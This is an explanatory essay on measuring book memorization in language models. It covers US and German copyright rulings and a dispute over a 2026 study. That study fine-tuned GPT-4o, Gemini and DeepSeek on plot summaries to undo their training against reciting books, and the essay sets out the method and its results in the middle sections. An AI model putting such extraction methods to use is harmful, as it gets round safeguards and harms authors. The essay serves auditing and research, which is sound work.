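A low overlap figure helped Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, decided in June 2025 by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A group of authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, and Meta relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Legal Newsline quotes Judge Vince Chhabria's finding that Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even in response to adversarial prompts. According to Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, neither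 side's expert could get the models to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks, and Meta had trained the models further to prevent such output.

This was good evidence that Llama's outputs did not replace the books, since nobody would read 50 words instead of buying a novel. The law firm Finnegan explains that the court therefore rejected the authors' claim that such extracts harmed the market for their books.

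The same finding is weak evidence of how much text the model's weights store. Researchers usually accept an exact match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorization, so if the experts obtained consecutive runs close to the 50-word limit, Llama had probably memorized those passages. The limit may also reflect Meta's further training rather than the amount of memorized text. The limit applied only to the plaintiffs' books, not to *Harry Potter* or *1984*.

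Chhabria found another argument more promising, that a model might produce so many competing books on similar subjects and in similar genres that people buy fewer of the originals. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) calls this "market dilution". An overlap score has almost no bearing on this claim, because a new romance novel can take sales from an older one without sharing a sentence with it. The authors suing Meta lost on this point because they presented too little evidence.

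Lemley and Cooper note that in 2025, judges in New York let plaintiffs proceed with some claims that outputs of OpenAI's models were too similar to the plaintiffs' works. In 2024, a judge in California dismissed the broader theory that every output of a model infringes the copyright in the books used to train it. Plaintiffs who complain about outputs therefore need actual examples, and a measure of literal overlap can help find them.

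German courts have already decided cases based on what a model's weights contain. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA claimed that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich* describes such questions, for example a request for the chorus of a named song, as decisive.

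On 11 November 2025, the court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that both memorizing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were acts of reproduction, according to Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining, which covers preparing training data but, in the court's view, not the training itself. The law firm CMS explains that the weights stored the lyrics only as probabilities spread over many parameters, but that this did not change the outcome because the model could output the lyrics in recognizable form. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

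The Munich court inferred from the outputs that the weights held the lyrics. That inference is sound when the output is long and distinctive, but a refusal to give the lyrics would not have shown that the weights lacked them. The case also shows gaps in the research measures. Near-verbatim recall would not count any chorus of fewer than 100 words, and Barmina and colleagues did not test requests for a named work.

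The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026 and ordered it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). It found infringement in the training, the model's memorization of the songs, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which stores a work with some loss of detail. On this view, an inexact copy in the weights can still be a copy, so the absence of exact matches would not be a complete defence. The decision conflicts with the English ruling on Stable Diffusion.

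American courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a book. The US Copyright Office says they can, although Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no case to support this. If courts agree with the Office, they could order the destruction of a model, because copyright law allows them to order the destruction of infringing copies. A developer could still argue that the copy in the weights was fair use.

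The legality of training is also unsettled in the United States, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 5 November 2026). Two federal judges in California, including Chhabria, found in 2025 that training language models on books could be fair use. A federal court in Delaware, and later an appeals court, ruled against Ross, a legal research company that had trained its software on material from its competitor Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the appeals judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in cases that do.

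## Setting a minimum match length and a negative control

Overlap can also overstate memorization. Some short matches occur by chance or because the prompt supplied the words. If an auditor adds up enough of them, a model can seem to have memorized most of a book when it has memorized very little of it. A dispute over one 2026 study shows how this can happen and how to guard against it.

### Turning plot summaries back into books

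In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could undo the training that stops commercial models from reciting books. (This is a different group from the one that deleted texts and retrained its models.) Liu and colleagues gave the models only descriptions of what happens in a book, whereas earlier extraction studies had given models at least an opening line.

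They cut each book into passages of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized each passage at half its length, keeping the events in order. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original passages. Finally, they gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 outputs for each passage.

A book's score is the share of its words covered by matches pooled from all the outputs. A match is a run of at least five words that appears in both the book and an output. Any five-word sequences that also appear in the prompt are removed from the matches before scoring. Testing 81 books on three models gave 243 scores, the highest around 85% to 90%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, it reproduced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*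 in a single output.

The researchers had good reason to think these words came from pretraining. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels averaged 48.5% on 51 books by 32 other authors, and they could not have learned those books, or their authors' styles, from Murakami. The average was higher than the 35.2% from fine-tuning and testing on the same author, probably because the 51 books included more bestsellers. On *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced far fewer long matches. Liu and colleagues concluded that real literature reactivates what a model has already memorized and that synthetic stories do not.

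### Cooper's objections

In September 2026 Cooper, who had led several of the extraction studies described earlier, published a critique of the paper after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using it in court. Cooper mainly objected to the five-word minimum, which is far below the usual 50 tokens (about 37 words). Researchers require that length because shorter matches are too often coincidences. In 24 of the 243 cases, the score was between 20% and 51% although no output matched its own passage for more than 20 words.

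One of these cases is GPT-4o on the romance novel *The Love Hypothesis*, where its coverage score was 43% but the longest match in any one output was 17 words. The 17-word figure could exclude longer matches with other parts of the book, which the coverage score includes. For some books, even the pooled matches were short. GPT-4o scored 25% on Han Kang's *Human Acts*, and the longest unbroken stretch covered by its outputs combined was 30 words.

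Cooper also objected that the summaries give away too much. In an invented example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and their decision to go down to the marsh. A model that has never seen the book could easily write the same eight words. The summary and the sentence share only four consecutive words, so the trimming step removes nothing and the whole match counts as memorization. The released code makes such matches more likely for GPT-4o, because it instructs the model to use every sentence of the summary in order.

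The third objection was that the researchers had tested no books that the models could not have seen. Their experiment with synthetic stories changed the fine-tuning data but not the book under test. In that experiment, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, about three times its score before fine-tuning, and Gemini scored 28.2%. The researchers call these scores "near-zero extraction" but treat similar scores in the main experiments as memorization.

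GPT-4o had probably seen *The Handmaid's Tale* in pretraining, so the 19.4% may include real memorization as well as false positives. After fine-tuning on the synthetic stories, DeepSeek wrote 90 consecutive words of the novel and Gemini wrote 64, so at least part of their coverage was real memorization. The control cannot measure how large that part was.

Cooper disputed the claim that such outputs could replace the books. Cooper estimated that generating them cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 per book. The user would also need a copy of the book, first to write the summaries and then to find and order the matching fragments.

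### Why five words are too few

Suppose a model that has never seen a book has a 50% chance of guessing each next word from a detailed summary. If the guesses are independent, it matches five particular words in a row with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%, and 37 with probability 0.5^37, or about 7 in a trillion. In 100 attempts, it would match the five words at least once about 96% of the time, but the chance of matching all 37 would be below one in a billion.

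Real text breaks the assumption of independence, because some passages are much more predictable than others and a correct word often makes the next one easier to guess. After "Once upon a", almost any model will write "time". Suppose that the model has a 90% chance of guessing each word correctly in half of all passages, and a 10% chance in the other half. The average is still 50%, but the chance of matching 37 words in a randomly chosen passage is about 1%, more than a billion times higher than before. A long minimum therefore removes most coincidences in ordinary prose but not in legal boilerplate or well-known quotations. An auditor has to measure how many remain by using text that the model has not seen.

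Cooper and colleagues measured this in their Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the share of passages whose next 10 or 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly.

| Length of match | Passages from the training data | False-positive rate from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be text that was predictable without memorization. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate is based on a single match, and the model turned out to have seen that text. After correcting for false positives, the probability-based method found more memorization at 50 tokens (2.64% of passages) than at 10 (1.06%).

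*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* used an even shorter minimum of five words, or about seven tokens. It also gave the models 100 attempts per passage and counted a match anywhere in the book. Unseen Wikipedia articles share about a third of their 7-word sequences with a large training set, so some overlap is inevitable under such a rule.

### What the revised paper answers

The November 2026 version of the paper reports match lengths, which Cooper had criticized the paper for omitting. The figures in the table below are approximate because they are average scores multiplied by the share of coverage from runs of each length.

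| Minimum run of words | Share of book covered, fine-tuned on Murakami | Share of book covered, fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.5% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 0.6% |

Liu and colleagues argue that short generic phrases do not explain the coverage, because runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of it in the Murakami experiment. But runs of five to nine words made up 77%. With the usual minimum of about 37 words, the average score would fall from 48.5% to between 3% and 6%.

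The models had memorized a few books extensively, which the averages don't show. Matching runs of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's outputs covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. For these books, a high score reflects real copying, and Cooper's description of the output as scattered fragments fits less well.

The revised paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books cover 0.9% of each other on average. When the researchers compared a book with the outputs generated for a different book, the average rose to 11.1%, probably in part because 100 outputs per passage provide far more text to match. The main scores are well above both averages. However, the outputs came from summaries with other characters and events, so the comparison cannot measure how many matches the right summary would produce without memorization. The main experiments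 cannot measure this either, because all 81 test books were published before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

In another new analysis, the researchers tested whether the summaries explain the results. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, they found almost no correlation between how much a summary shared with its passage and the length of the longest match the model produced. This is good evidence that the summaries did not cause the long matches, but Cooper had already accepted that a model could hardly assemble a 200-word match from a summary. The analysis provides little evidence about the short matches that make up most of the coverage, because it used only the longest match for each passage.

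The paper's comparison between models has a similar weakness. The three models' scores were strongly correlated across books (at least 0.90), which the researchers attribute to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries, and a phrase that is easy for one model to guess is usually easy for the others, so false matches would also make the scores correlate.

The study gives strong evidence that fine-tuning can bring out long memorized passages, including passages by authors who are not in the fine-tuning data. It does not support treating the coverage score as the share of a typical book that the models have memorized. The real share could be well above the few percent that long exact matches cover, because a model may reproduce memorized text with small changes that break up the matches.

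### Finding text that the model has not seen

A negative control for extraction runs the whole procedure on text that the model cannot have memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* includes two. In the first, the researchers tested Llama models on a novel published after the models were trained, and extracted none of it except the copyright notice. In the second, they tested books from Books3 on Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The second control is weaker because it changes the model as well as its exposure to the text.

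The control text should resemble the text under test. Cooper and colleagues paired books by the same author, one published before Llama 3.1's training cutoff and one published after. They paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the same series. The later book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly memorized, so they removed such quotations. They set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage of the later book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 53% of *The Hunger Games*. In another pair, only one passage of the older book, *Killer Instinct*, passed the threshold.

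A control can also reveal when the prompt, rather than the model's memory, accounts for a match. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and treats success as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. It therefore cannot show that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, though the model may well have done so.

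Good controls are sometimes unavailable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that it can be hard to be certain a sequence was absent from a model's training data, even when that data is known. An auditor testing Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories has to use other mysteries as controls, because he can't write new ones, and should state that the controls are only loosely matched to the stories.

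### A procedure for claims based on overlap

1. Before generating any text, fix the minimum match length and the number of outputs per prompt. For prose, 50 tokens is a sensible default. An auditor who chooses the minimum after seeing the results can pick one that gives the desired answer.
2. Remove what the prompt supplied. Deleting shared five-word sequences is not enough if the prompt also gives names, events and their order. Repeat the test with much less detailed summaries to see whether the matches depend on them.
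3. Run the same pipeline on works published after the model's training, with the same fine-tuning, the same kind of prompt and the same number of outputs. Match the author or genre where possible, and remove quotations from older works.
4. Report the distribution of match lengths for both sets of works. Separate matches within a single output from stretches pieced together from several, and count matches anywhere in the book in both cases.
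5. Report the cost, and whether the user needs a copy of the work to write the prompts or to recognize the matches.

With a negative control, even short matches can be useful evidence, as Cooper acknowledges. Suppose books in the training data scored 49% with a five-word minimum and closely matched unseen books scored 15%. The 34-point difference would suggest substantial memorization, even though no single five-word match would prove it. If the unseen books scored 45%, nearly all of the apparent memorization could be due to coincidence and help from the prompt.
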